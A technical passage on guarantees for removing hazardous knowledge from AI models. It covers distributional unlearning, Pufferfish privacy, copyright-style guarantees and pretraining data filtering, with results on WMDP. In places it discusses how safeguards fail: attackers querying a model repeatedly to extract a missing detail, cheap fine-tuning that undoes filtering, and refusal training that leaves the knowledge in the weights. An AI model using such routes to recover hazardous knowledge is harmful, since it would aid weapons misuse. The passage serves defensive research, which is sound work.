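Documents about a subject have typical words, claims and questions, which a probability distribution can describe by giving each possible document a probability. The documents a developer has found are a sample from this distribution, and the goal is to forget the whole distribution. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) call this approach distributional unlearning in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, and give toxic language and biases as examples of unwanted subjects.

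### The definition

Let p₁ be the unwanted distribution, p₂ the distribution to keep, and p the distribution of the training data after the developer has edited it. The edited data achieve (α, ε)-distributional unlearning if

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts examples from another. KL(p₁ ‖ p) is the average of ln(p₁(x)/p(x)) over examples x from p₁, measured in nats. At 1 nat, p makes a typical unwanted example about 2.7 times less likely than p₁ does, and at 4 nats about 55 times. The ε in this definition limits the damage to the retained data and is different from the privacy parameter ε.

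This definition sets a minimum amount of removal. The developer may remove as much more as they like, provided the retained data stay within ε, whereas a model fails certified unlearning if it contains much less knowledge than the retraining reference. But the definition applies to the training data, not the model, so after choosing what to delete, the developer still has to retrain or use an unlearning method.

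### The trade-off curve

Allouah and colleagues work out the cost of forgetting for Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. The smallest possible ε for a given α is

ε = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))², for α ≥ KL(p₁ ‖ p₂)

For such curves, the divergence is half the squared distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations, so its square root behaves like a distance along a line. If p₁ is to the left of p₂ on this line, the best place for p is on the same line, to the right of p₁ and as far from it as α requires. If that point is beyond p₂, ε is the resulting divergence between p₂ and p.

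| Gap between the subjects, KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) | Removal wanted, α | Smallest cost, ε | How much less likely a typical retained example becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | no change |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | no change |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.25 | 9.5 times |

In the rows with no cost, p = p₂, meaning the developer deletes everything on the subject and keeps the rest. If the gap is 4 nats, this achieves a removal of 4 without distorting the harmless data. If the gap is 0.25, as it might be when hazardous and harmless material are closely entwined, it achieves a removal of only 0.25, and a typical hazardous document is just 1.3 times less likely under the remaining data than under the hazardous distribution. To reach 4, the developer would also have to distort the harmless data. Nobody appears to have measured these gaps for text about weapons, so 0.25 is only an illustration.

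### From data to predictions

A developer cares about what a model predicts, so Allouah and colleagues connect the two. Let each example have an input, such as a question, and a correct output, such as its answer. The log-loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct output. Let h be the best possible predictor for the edited data, and h₁ and h₂ the best for the unwanted and retained data. Then

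loss of h on p₁ − loss of h₁ on p₁ ≥ α − δ₁

loss of h on p₂ − loss of h₂ on p₂ ≤ ε − δ₂

The correction terms δ₁ and δ₂ are the divergences between the inputs (the questions) alone, so subtracting them leaves only the part of the distance that comes from the answers. The second correction can only reduce the damage to retained data, so ε is an upper bound on that damage. A developer who can tolerate an extra loss of 0.1 nats on retained data can set ε to 0.1. On the Gaussian curve, the removal can then reach about 3 nats if the gap is 2 nats.

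The first correction is more of a problem. Allouah and colleagues note that δ₁ can't exceed the total divergence, but it can equal it, and then the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose the 5,000 documents from the earlier example, which explain a hazardous procedure, are in a training set of 10 billion documents that contains nothing else like them. A typical hazardous document is then about two million times less likely in the training data than in the hazardous distribution, a divergence of 14.5 nats. The data would meet a target of α = 4 before the developer deleted anything.

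A model trained on those data could still learn the procedure, because a user's question leads directly to the subject however rare it is. The correction term, δ₁, accounts for this. Nearly all of the 14.5 nats come from the rarity of the questions, so δ₁ is also about 14.5 and the guaranteed rise in loss is about zero. So α alone means very little for a rare subject. The developer would need to estimate how much the edit changes the answers to hazardous questions, which is harder than comparing two sets of documents.

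### Which documents to delete

Allouah and colleagues assume that the developer already has samples of both distributions, for example from a keyword search, and ask which of the unwanted samples to delete first. Their basic rule has four steps:

1. Calculate the average of the retained samples.
2. Score each unwanted sample by its distance from that average.
3. Delete the samples with the highest scores.
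4. Fit the model again to what remains.

Deleting the most distant samples has the most effect because they pull the data furthest towards the unwanted subject. For comments and photographs, the researchers measured distance between numerical summaries of the items. They also tried variants of the rule, such as one that favours samples both close to the unwanted average and far from the retained one.

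The table gives the share of unwanted samples that had to be deleted to halve a model's recall or accuracy on the unwanted data. For the simulated Gaussians, the target was half the divergence that deleting all the unwanted samples would produce.

| Unwanted data | Random deletion | Best selective rule | Saving over random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated Gaussian, close to the retained one | 65% | 18% | 72% |
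| Simulated Gaussian, far from the retained one | 65% | 50% | 23% |
| Profane comments (Jigsaw) | 100% | 85% | 15% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Cat photographs (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 50% | 38% |

The paper's own headline figure, a saving of 15 to 82%, compares the selective rule with deleting every unwanted sample.

The largest saving is less impressive because the rule saved the most deletions where there was the least to forget. The two close Gaussians had centres half a standard deviation apart, so deleting every unwanted sample would produce a divergence of only 0.125 nats. Half that divergence makes a typical unwanted example about 6% less likely.

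The profane comments are the closest match to dual-use knowledge. They made up 8.6% of a collection used to train a toxicity classifier. Profanity is a useful clue to toxicity in general, so when Allouah and colleagues deleted all the profane comments, the classifier became much worse at judging the others. Deleting only some of them avoided this, but the classifier still recognised profane comments well until about 80% of them were gone.

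Deleting 85% of 5,000 documents about a hazardous procedure would leave 750, which the *ContinuousBench* results suggest could still be enough to teach a model the procedure. Selective deletion makes more sense as a way to reduce computation, since many unlearning methods take longer as the forget set grows. SalUn, which adjusts the weights most involved in the unwanted data, brought accuracy on cats down to 20% using 55% of the cat photographs with selective deletion, compared with 68% with random deletion.

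The order of deletion is also questionable for safety, because how far a document is from ordinary science doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The rule starts with the documents that least resemble harmless ones, so a dangerous procedure written up as a routine laboratory method would be among the last deleted.

Results on toxic comments may not carry over to knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats removing toxic language and removing dangerous knowledge as separate problems, because evidence from inside models suggests they could differ. A classifier can often recognise an insult from its wording, but the danger in a technical document depends on what a reader could do with it.

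### A version based on hypothesis tests

*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) defines the distance between two distributions by how easily a tester could tell them apart. The tester receives a sample and has to decide whether it came from the edited data or from the unwanted distribution. The tester can make two errors, rejecting edited data or accepting unwanted data. The trade-off function T(p, p₁) gives the lowest possible rate of wrong acceptance for each permitted rate of wrong rejection, so a low curve means the two are easy to tell apart. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* uses the same curves to describe privacy.

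The definition requires

T(p, p₁) ≤ f_d and T(p, p₂) ≥ f_c

where f_d and f_c are reference curves that the developer chooses. A natural choice is the curve for two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. The edited data must then be at least as easy to tell from the unwanted distribution as two Gaussians with centres α apart, and at least as hard to tell from the retained distribution as two with centres ε apart. Data that satisfy this definition also satisfy a matching version of the one based on KL divergence.

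If Δ is the distance between the unwanted and retained centres in standard deviations, the best possible trade-off is

α = Δ + ε

This is the earlier curve in different units. A gap of 4 nats is 2.8 standard deviations, a removal of 9 nats is 4.2, and the resulting loss of 1 nat is the remaining 1.4. If a single sample is equally likely to come from either distribution, the best possible tester could identify its source 92% of the time at a gap of 4 nats but only 64% of the time at 0.25 nats, compared with 50% for guessing. Pandey and Kulkarni also derive trade-offs for other distributions, including Poisson distributions, which suit counts such as the number of times a word occurs in a document.

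The composition rule covers several kinds of data at once, such as toxic text together with inappropriate images. If the edited text and the edited images each meet the definition, the combination does too, with reference curves that describe both together. For Gaussian curves, the combined distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. Removal distances of 3 and 4 become 5, and preservation distances of 0.6 and 0.8 become 1, so the damage accumulates along with the forgetting. As the number of kinds grows, the combined curves can only approach members of a family that includes the Gaussian and Poisson curves. The rule assumes that the kinds of data are independent, but a written protocol and a video of someone following it are dependent.

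Pandey and Kulkarni's finite-sample guarantees are weaker. For both random deletion and the distance rule, they reach only α ≤ Δ − ε, well short of the theoretical Δ + ε, because deleting unwanted samples moves the average of the data towards the retained centre but not past it. Neither rule could therefore achieve the removal of 9 nats at a cost of 1, or of 4 nats at a cost of 2.25, shown in the table of costs. To achieve those, a developer would also have to delete the harmless documents that most resemble the hazardous ones, or add data that differ from the hazardous documents more than the existing harmless ones do.

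The two papers also disagree about when the distance rule is worth using. Allouah and colleagues argue that it helps most when the distributions are close. Pandey and Kulkarni find that, for one-dimensional Gaussians, the rule has a better guarantee than random deletion only if the distributions are far enough apart and the developer deletes at least about half of the unwanted samples. The simulation with close Gaussians supports Allouah and colleagues. Pandey and Kulkarni's bound is probably too pessimistic in that case, because it allows for all the surviving samples being on the same side, as far away as the cutoff permits.

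### An average and one right answer

Suppose a developer overcomes these difficulties and raises the average loss on hazardous questions by 4 nats. If the rise is the same for every question, a model that used to answer correctly 90% of the time now does so 1.6% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can recognise the right answer and asks 100 times still has an 81% chance of getting it.

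The rise is unlikely to be the same for every question. It could be 40 nats on a tenth of the questions and zero on the others, and the average would still be 4. If the attacker lacks one detail, the probability of that detail matters, and an average doesn't limit it. Certified unlearning has other drawbacks as a way to remove a subject, but it does limit how far the answer to each question can differ from the reference. The average also depends on what counts as one example. If an example is a 1,000-token document, 4 nats is 0.004 nats per token, which could mean slightly worse predictions throughout and no practical loss of knowledge.

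Pandey and Kulkarni add a guarantee that doesn't use log-loss. It implies that some measurement with values between −1 and 1 has a clearly different average on the edited data than on the unwanted distribution. But that measurement could reflect any feature of the data, including layout or writing style. If hazardous papers use an unusual format, the two distributions are easy to tell apart even if a model could still learn the procedure from the edited data.

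The guarantees also depend on good samples of both distributions. Both methods require the hazardous documents to be found beforehand, and the retained sample matters just as much. If the retained sample contains only general web text, a small ε is no evidence that the model will still be useful for vaccine research. Pandey and Kulkarni list incomplete or noisy retained data as an open problem. Their paper is entirely theoretical, and Allouah and colleagues tested their rules on simulated numbers and small classifiers, so neither paper provides evidence about large language models.

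### Overlap inside models

Experiments on language models give a better idea of how much damage entanglement causes. *PreUnlearn* (2026) separates the effects of unlearning into the intended loss of knowledge, damage to other knowledge in the same domain, and damage to distant domains. It tries to predict the damage in advance from features of the forget set and the test questions. For dual-use subjects, the damage within the domain is the main worry.

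In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) designed a method to remove hazardous knowledge without damaging harmless knowledge of the same subject. The method runs harmless questions from a dual-use subject through a model, records the internal activations, and finds the directions that contain most of their variation. It then allows only weight changes that do not affect those directions. In the edited layers, 95% of the variation fitted into about 8% of the available dimensions. In the main stream of activations that runs between layers, 95% of the variation took up 26.6% of the dimensions, and 99% took up 59%. There therefore seemed to be plenty of room to remove hazardous knowledge while preserving harmless knowledge.

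Ronchetti tested this on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives results for the version that trains a small set of additional weights and protects the directions that hold 95% of the variation. WMDP-Cyber is the cybersecurity part of the WMDP test, and MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25% on either.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
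| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 38.4% | 28.1% | 52.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 49.3% | 48.0% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.7% | 42.1% | 58.0% | 58.2% |

Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost general knowledge in nearly the same proportion. Its margin above random guessing fell by 77% on WMDP-Cyber and by 73% on MMLU. When Ronchetti protected 99% of the variation, Granite kept more general knowledge, scoring 43% on MMLU, but its WMDP-Cyber score also rose to 33%. He found this pattern in every configuration where the hazardous-knowledge score fell substantially.

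The other models kept their facts, though Qwen became much more likely to refuse, and its compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers a model towards refusal and doesn't erase what it knows. He also reports that all four models kept an accuracy of at least 99.6% on harmless questions from the same subjects. However, this measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal as accurate, so it doesn't show whether the answers remained correct.

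The losses in Granite might come from a crude method and not from entanglement itself. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) separates the two possibilities by changing only the model. The experiment used six language models with 254 million parameters, all trained on English Wikipedia. A technique called selective gradient masking directed what the models learned about biology into a separate part of the weights. The share of training steps that used this technique varied across the models, so biology was separated from everything else to different degrees.

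Three standard unlearning methods then removed biology from each model. At the same level of forgetting, damage to other knowledge was about four times smaller in the models with the most separation under two of the methods, and 1.3 times smaller under the third. This is direct evidence that entanglement inside a model causes some of the damage.

The experiment also shows that a distributional guarantee, which depends only on the data, can't predict how difficult it will be to make a model forget. All six models learned from the same encyclopaedia, so the divergence between biology text and other text was identical for all of them, yet the difficulty of forgetting differed by as much as a factor of four. The experiment doesn't show that developers could separate hazardous knowledge as cleanly, because biology is much easier to tell apart from the rest of Wikipedia than the study of making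 a virus more transmissible is from vaccine research.

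## Guarantees about a named secret

Even with a limit on the average loss over many questions, an attacker can still learn the one detail they need. In another kind of guarantee, the developer names what nobody should learn from the model, then proves a limit on how much the model can improve anyone's knowledge of it.

Such a limit needs a baseline, because an attacker can always guess. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) defines leakage as the logarithm of the ratio of the best possible attacker's success rate to the success rate of always guessing the most common answer. If guessing succeeds 25% of the time and the best attacker succeeds 50% of the time, the leakage is ln 2, or about 0.69. The same measure can compare an attacker who has two sources with one who has only the first. If the first source is the public web and the second is a model, the measure includes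 only what the model adds.

### Pufferfish privacy

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2012), in *A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy*, introduced a popular definition of this kind, Pufferfish privacy, and developed it at greater length in *Pufferfish*. To use it, someone who knows the field has to supply three things:

1. A list of secrets, which are statements such as "Bob has cancer".
2. Pairs of secrets that attackers should be unable to tell apart. The two statements in a pair can't both be true.
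3. A set of probability distributions over possible datasets, each describing what some attacker might believe about how the data arose.

Whoever chooses the pairs can control precisely what is protected. A hospital could list "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" as a pair but leave out the pair "Bob is ill" and "Bob is healthy". Attackers could then learn that Bob is ill but not which disease he has.

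Let s₁ and s₂ be a pair of secrets, and let θ be one of the distributions, under which both are possible. A procedure A satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every such pair and distribution and every possible output ω,

Pr[A(D) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D) = ω | s₂, θ]

and the same holds with s₁ and s₂ swapped. Differential privacy compares two fixed datasets, so its probabilities come only from the procedure's own randomness. Here the dataset D is random too, because the attacker doesn't know it.

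By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the odds of s₁ against s₂ by the ratio of the two probabilities in the inequality, so the guarantee means the odds can change by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose exactly one of the two secrets is true and an attacker gives s₁ a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 0.5, the factor is at most 1.65, so the odds can rise to 1.65 to 9, a probability of 15.5%. If the attacker sees ten such outputs and their privacy parameters add up to 5, the factor can be as high as 148, and the probability can reach 94%.

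| Belief beforehand | Highest belief after one output, ε = 0.5 | After four, ε = 2 | After ten, ε = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 45% | 94% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% | 99.3% |

### What attackers might believe

The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of distributions. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that differential privacy is a special case of Pufferfish, in which the secrets concern one person's record and every attacker believes the records are independent. If some attackers believe otherwise, differential privacy with the same ε no longer guarantees that their odds change by at most a factor of e^ε.

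In the earlier example of a contagious illness, either all 1,000 villagers have it or none do. To keep one villager's status secret from an attacker who knows this, the agency would need enough noise to hide the difference between a count of 0 and a count of 1,000. At ε = 0.1, the noise would change the count by about 10,000 on average. This would protect the villager's status, but nobody could tell from the count whether there was an outbreak.

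A guarantee against every conceivable attacker requires the procedure to behave almost identically on any two datasets, so it can't publish anything useful. This is another form of the no-free-lunch theorem. Assuming a single distribution is also risky, because an attacker with different beliefs may learn far more than the guarantee suggests. Kifer and Machanavajjhala therefore want an expert to choose a cautious but realistic set of distributions.

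### More than one output

Under differential privacy, the ε values of several outputs add up. Pufferfish guarantees don't always combine this way. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that leaks nothing about its secret when run once but can reveal the whole dataset when run twice.

Suppose the secret is whether Bob has cancer. The procedure prints two databases side by side, the real one and a random fake in which Bob's cancer status is reversed. The database in which he has cancer always goes on the left, so an attacker who sees one output learns nothing about whether he has cancer. But a second run keeps the real database and draws a new fake, so the attacker can look for the database that appears in both outputs. If there are 1,000 equally likely databases of each kind, this identifies the real one 99.9% of the time.

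Bai and colleagues tried two obvious repairs to the definition, treating every entry in the database as a secret and allowing for a range of similar attackers. In both cases, they found a procedure that met the definition but revealed everything after three runs on average.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala had already found one set of conditions under which the parameters do add up. Each assumed attacker must know so much that only one dataset is possible if s₁ is true and only one if s₂ is true. The definition then compares pairs of fixed datasets, as differential privacy does. Bai and colleagues show that if the parameters are to add up, and to keep doing so after an analyst processes the outputs further, the extra conditions on the procedure must have the same form as the inequality of differential privacy. They recommend starting with a differentially private procedure and calculating what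 its ε implies for the named secrets.

As with differential privacy, a Pufferfish guarantee for a published model's weights would cover any number of questions put to the model. If a developer trains a series of models on much the same data, the guarantee for one model would not by itself cover the whole series, because each release is another output.

### Related definitions

Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, measure what differential privacy achieves when people's records are related. Their inferential privacy parameter limits how much a mechanism's output can shift an attacker's odds between two possible values of a person's record, for any of a given set of starting beliefs. It equals differential privacy's ε when records are independent, but can be much larger when they are correlated. As ε rises from zero, the inferential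 parameter may grow slowly until ε reaches a critical value, then rise sharply. Documents about one laboratory procedure are strongly correlated because they all describe the same thing, so a small ε for each document is poor evidence that the procedure is protected.

Pufferfish compares what an attacker believes before and after seeing the output. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) instead compares the attacker's beliefs after seeing the real output with their beliefs after seeing an output computed from a "scrubbed" dataset. Whoever applies the definition chooses what to keep private and what to scrub, and these can differ. In one of the paper's examples, the private information is a single student's record, and the scrubbed dataset leaves out the student's entire school. The real output must reveal almost nothing about the student beyond what some procedure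 could reveal from the other schools' data. Like Pufferfish, this definition composes only under extra conditions.

Bassily and colleagues chose this baseline to permit findings about a population, such as the link between smoking and cancer. A developer could use it more strictly by making a dangerous detail the private information and scrubbing the full subject set. This would resemble the retraining reference that Triantafillou and colleagues propose for subject removal, but it would set no minimum on what the model must know. The definition accepts any procedure that uses only the scrubbed data, so a developer could meet it by retraining without the subject and then suppressing whatever the model could still infer.

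Attribute privacy protects a property of the whole dataset. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) describes it as a special case of Pufferfish in which each secret is a possible value of some statistic. Kifer and Machanavajjhala give the example of a shipping company that wants to publish data on traffic and fuel use without revealing how many vehicles it owns. They suggest hiding a total over n records only to within about √n (100 for 10,000 records), because someone who knew the general pattern of the business could estimate it that closely anyway. They leave more general secrets of this kind to future work.

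Distribution privacy hides facts about the distribution that produced the data, such as the true population average. It is easy to confuse with distributional privacy, an older definition by Blum, Ligett and Roth that instead aims to protect everything except the distribution.

Of these definitions, attribute and distribution privacy come closest to what a safety developer wants, because the secret they protect can be a general fact. But they still treat that fact as something that could have been different in another dataset.

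### A guarantee for copyright

Copyright researchers have also looked for a guarantee about something more specific than a model's training records. In American law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar to its original elements. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a definition called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work C, it compares the model with a safe model trained without access to C. In its strictest version, the model is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every set E of outputs,

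Pr[model's output is in E | x] ≤ 2^k · Pr[safe model's output is in E | x]

The number k is measured in bits. Suppose a model that had never seen a certain poem would produce it with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or less than once in a quadrillion attempts. At k = 10, the real model could produce it at most about once in a trillion attempts.

Vyas and colleagues also give a way to build such a model:

1. Split the training data into two halves so that each copyrighted work is in only one of them.
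2. Train one model on each half.
3. For each possible output, take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%.

In the paper's example, each of two models outputs a different memorised work half the time and otherwise behaves normally. Neither model outputs the other's memorised work, so the lower of their two probabilities is zero for each work, and the combined model never produces either one. It still keeps everything the two models have in common, and k is 1 bit.

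Vyas and colleagues explain why differential privacy is poorly suited to protecting copyright. Leaking a few bits can ruin someone's privacy, but that is too little information to make up a copyrighted work. Differential privacy also restricts the model itself, whereas they treat copyright as a matter of what the model produces. A model whose weights contained all its training data could still meet their standard, near access-freeness, if it never reproduced any of that data.

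Copyright protects only the expression of an idea. The US Copyright Act of 1976 does not protect any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". A developer worried about weapons wants to remove exactly these things from a model, however they are worded.

Near access-freeness therefore works poorly for hazardous knowledge. If 5,000 documents explain a dangerous procedure, each half of the data would have about 2,500 of them. The models trained on each half would both learn the procedure, and the combined model would keep it. A small k is also less reassuring for a fact than for a poem. If a missing detail has eight equally likely values, a safe model produces the correct value one time in eight, and k = 3 allows the real model to produce it every time.

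Other researchers doubt that this approach works even for copyright. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) argues that definitions based on privacy forbid too much, because the law sometimes encourages people to reuse protected material, and also too little, because a model that was never trained on a work may have been trained on another that quotes it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still let users copy a work word for word. The guarantee covers one prompt chosen without knowledge of the training data, but not a series of prompts or a single prompt based on a work's unprotected ideas.

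Despite the debate, *DCS* (2026), a paper on detecting infringement in several media, still uses the mathematics of differential privacy to describe the memorisation of copyrighted works.

### What benign users lose

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, apply the idea of a named secret to dangerous knowledge. They start with a question that a malicious person wants answered and the set of answers that would be harmful. For each harmful answer, they multiply the person's belief in it after using the model by the logarithm of how many times larger that belief became. They then add up the results and average over the replies the model might give.

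Weighting by the final belief distinguishes cases that a simple ratio would treat alike. A rise from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98 nats, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, also ninefold, counts as only 0.02 nats because the person still has almost no idea of the answer.

A safety guarantee would keep this leakage below a limit ε for every attacker in some assumed set and every choice of k questions. If the guarantee covers one question at a time, the limit for k questions is kε plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. An attacker who starts with 10% confidence in the correct answer can gain at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, by becoming certain. A limit of 0.01 nats per question therefore no longer constrains this attacker after about 230 questions, even if the extra term is zero.

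Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that meets the leakage limit by answering a random fraction of questions and returning nothing for the rest. If the worst question could leak 2 nats and the limit is 0.1 nats, the mechanism answers 5% of the time, including for benign users whose questions go through it.

They then prove a limit on usefulness that applies to any such mechanism. What a benign user can learn from one reply is at most the sum of three amounts:

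- the leakage limit ε
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if the answer to the attacker's question were known
- the amount by which the reply makes an attacker more confident of harmless answers

The bound uses whichever malicious question and attacker give the lowest total. If a vaccine researcher asks about something unrelated to any malicious question, the middle term is large and the bound barely limits what the researcher can learn. If the researcher and an attacker need the same fact, that term is zero. The last term could still be large if the model steered attackers towards a harmless answer, but when the harmful answer is true, this would mean misleading them. With a truthful model, the researcher could learn little more than ε allows the attacker to learn.

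### A fact that is always true

Pufferfish was designed for secrets that differ from one database to another. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) describes the secrets as possible facts about the database. For example, Bob has cancer in some databases and not in others, and the guarantee compares the two cases. A hazardous fact is about the world and does not vary this way. If a dangerous procedure works with catalyst A and fails with catalyst B, no real dataset comes from a world in which B works.

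A developer who considers only the real world gets an empty guarantee. The Pufferfish inequality applies only to distributions under which each secret has some chance of being true. If A works with certainty under every distribution, the inequality never applies, and a model that explains the whole procedure satisfies the guarantee. Coupled-worlds privacy has the same gap. Its comparison procedure must not use the scrubbed documents, but if those documents are the same in every dataset under consideration, the comparison procedure can have them built in.

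The developer therefore has to model the attacker's uncertainty about which catalyst works as randomness, and imagine the papers, textbooks and forum posts that people would have written if catalyst B had worked instead of A. The guarantee then requires training to produce nearly the same distribution of models in either case. At ε = 0.5, someone who starts out considering A and B equally likely can become at most 62% confident about which one works. This limit applies equally to an attacker and to a safety inspector who needs to know whether a factory's stock of catalyst A is dangerous.

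Training the model to give the wrong answer doesn't help, because the wrong answer also depends on the truth. Anyone who knew about the policy could reverse the answer. Refusing to answer can work for a model that users reach only through a company's servers, if it refuses in the same way whichever answer is true. But if the weights are public and still contain the answer, the guarantee fails.

A harder question is what else would be different in the imagined world. Suppose A works because of a general rule about metals. If the developer imagines a world in which that rule is false, much of the chemistry literature would be different, and the model could behave the same way in both worlds only if it had not learned the rule. If the developer instead changes only the documents about the procedure, the model can explain the rule. An expert could then work out from the rule that the answer is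 A, and this would not count as leakage under the guarantee.

This difficulty mostly disappears for arbitrary details. The location of a secret store of explosives, like the phone number in the earlier example, could have been different without changing anything else. The developer could list the possible locations and leave out every document that depends on which one is correct. Training would then be identical whichever location was correct, so ε = 0. The same method works in principle for the catalyst, but the developer would also have to leave out any harmless research that relied on the result.

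### The list of secrets

Kifer and Machanavajjhala have an expert in the field list the secrets, and this expert doesn't need to know about privacy. For hazardous knowledge the expert would be a weapons specialist, and the list itself could be dangerous. If a public certificate stated that nobody can tell from the model whether a synthesis uses catalyst A or B, an attacker would know to try those two. If the developer kept the list secret, outsiders couldn't judge what the certificate covered.

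The list of secrets also has to be complete because a Pufferfish guarantee, unlike private training, does not cover a secret that nobody has identified. If a weapon can be made in two ways and the expert lists only one, a user can still learn the other from the model.

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP already have roughly the right format, since each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. If a guarantee at ε = 0.5 covered every pair of options, someone who began with no preference could become at most 35% confident in the right answer. But a low score wouldn't establish such a guarantee, because another prompt or further training might bring out more of the model's knowledge.

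No one appears to have computed a useful bound of this kind on what a large language model reveals about a hazardous subject. Bai and colleagues demonstrate their method on Markov chains, sequences where each step depends only on the one before. Glukhov and colleagues' limit requires the worst case over every assumed attacker and every possible prompt, which they define but don't calculate for a real model. Vyas and colleagues tested their method on language models, but their bound is about copying particular works. Bailie and Gong (2024), in *General Inferential Limits Under Differential and Pufferfish Privacy*, derive limits on inference that hold for almost any data and prior beliefs, but a developer must already have a value of ε to use them.

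Private training is one way to get a value for ε. Suppose the training data for the two imagined worlds differed only in the 1,270 sequences that support a fact in the earlier VaultGemma example. At ε = 2, each replaced sequence adds 4 to the total ε, which comes to 5,080 even ignoring δ. An ε of 30 would already allow a belief to rise from a probability of one in a billion to 99.99%.

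## Can all the training data on a hazardous subject be found?

A guarantee about a subject depends on how well a search finds the documents that teach it, whether the guarantee refers to a retrained model, a distribution or a named secret. Data filtering relies on this search most directly, because it gives no protection against documents the search misses.

### Leaving a subject out of training

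O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give the strongest evidence that this can work. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, trying to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and about half of the last 50 billion came from scientific papers, Wikipedia and collections of questions and instructions.

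The main filter removes any document that contains two or more of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted the terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, had selected as relevant to biological threats. A less strict version sends the matching documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise relevant text, and removes only those the classifier flags.

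The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, and guessing scores 25% on it. In the version with the options hidden, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without including the other options in the prompt.

| Training data | Documents removed, first stage | Documents removed, last stage | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
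| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Term list throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Term list, with classifier in last stage | 8.42% | 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing, or barely better, when the answer options were hidden. When they could see the options, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, even though O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering hardly changed general scores.

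The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of later training on the missing subject, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the filtering for less than $100.

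One reason for caution is that the unfiltered model also contained little knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it answered half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the same questions right.

Later studies trained models of many sizes to see whether filtering still works as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing whole documents left a model that predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing only the medical tokens left a model that did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtered model scored close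 to chance on questions from medical entrance and licensing exams.

Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, filtered subjects including cybersecurity and nuclear physics out of the training data of language models with up to 5 billion parameters. In all three studies, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

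The growing gap is encouraging, but the filtered models also improved with size. One of the protein tests measures how well a model's predictions about mutations correlate with laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, and by 0.071 between the smallest and largest filtered ones, which had trained on no viral proteins. Filtering prevented most of the improvement, and the rest must have come from training on other proteins.

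Filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can be toxic without precise knowledge.

### What developers say they filter

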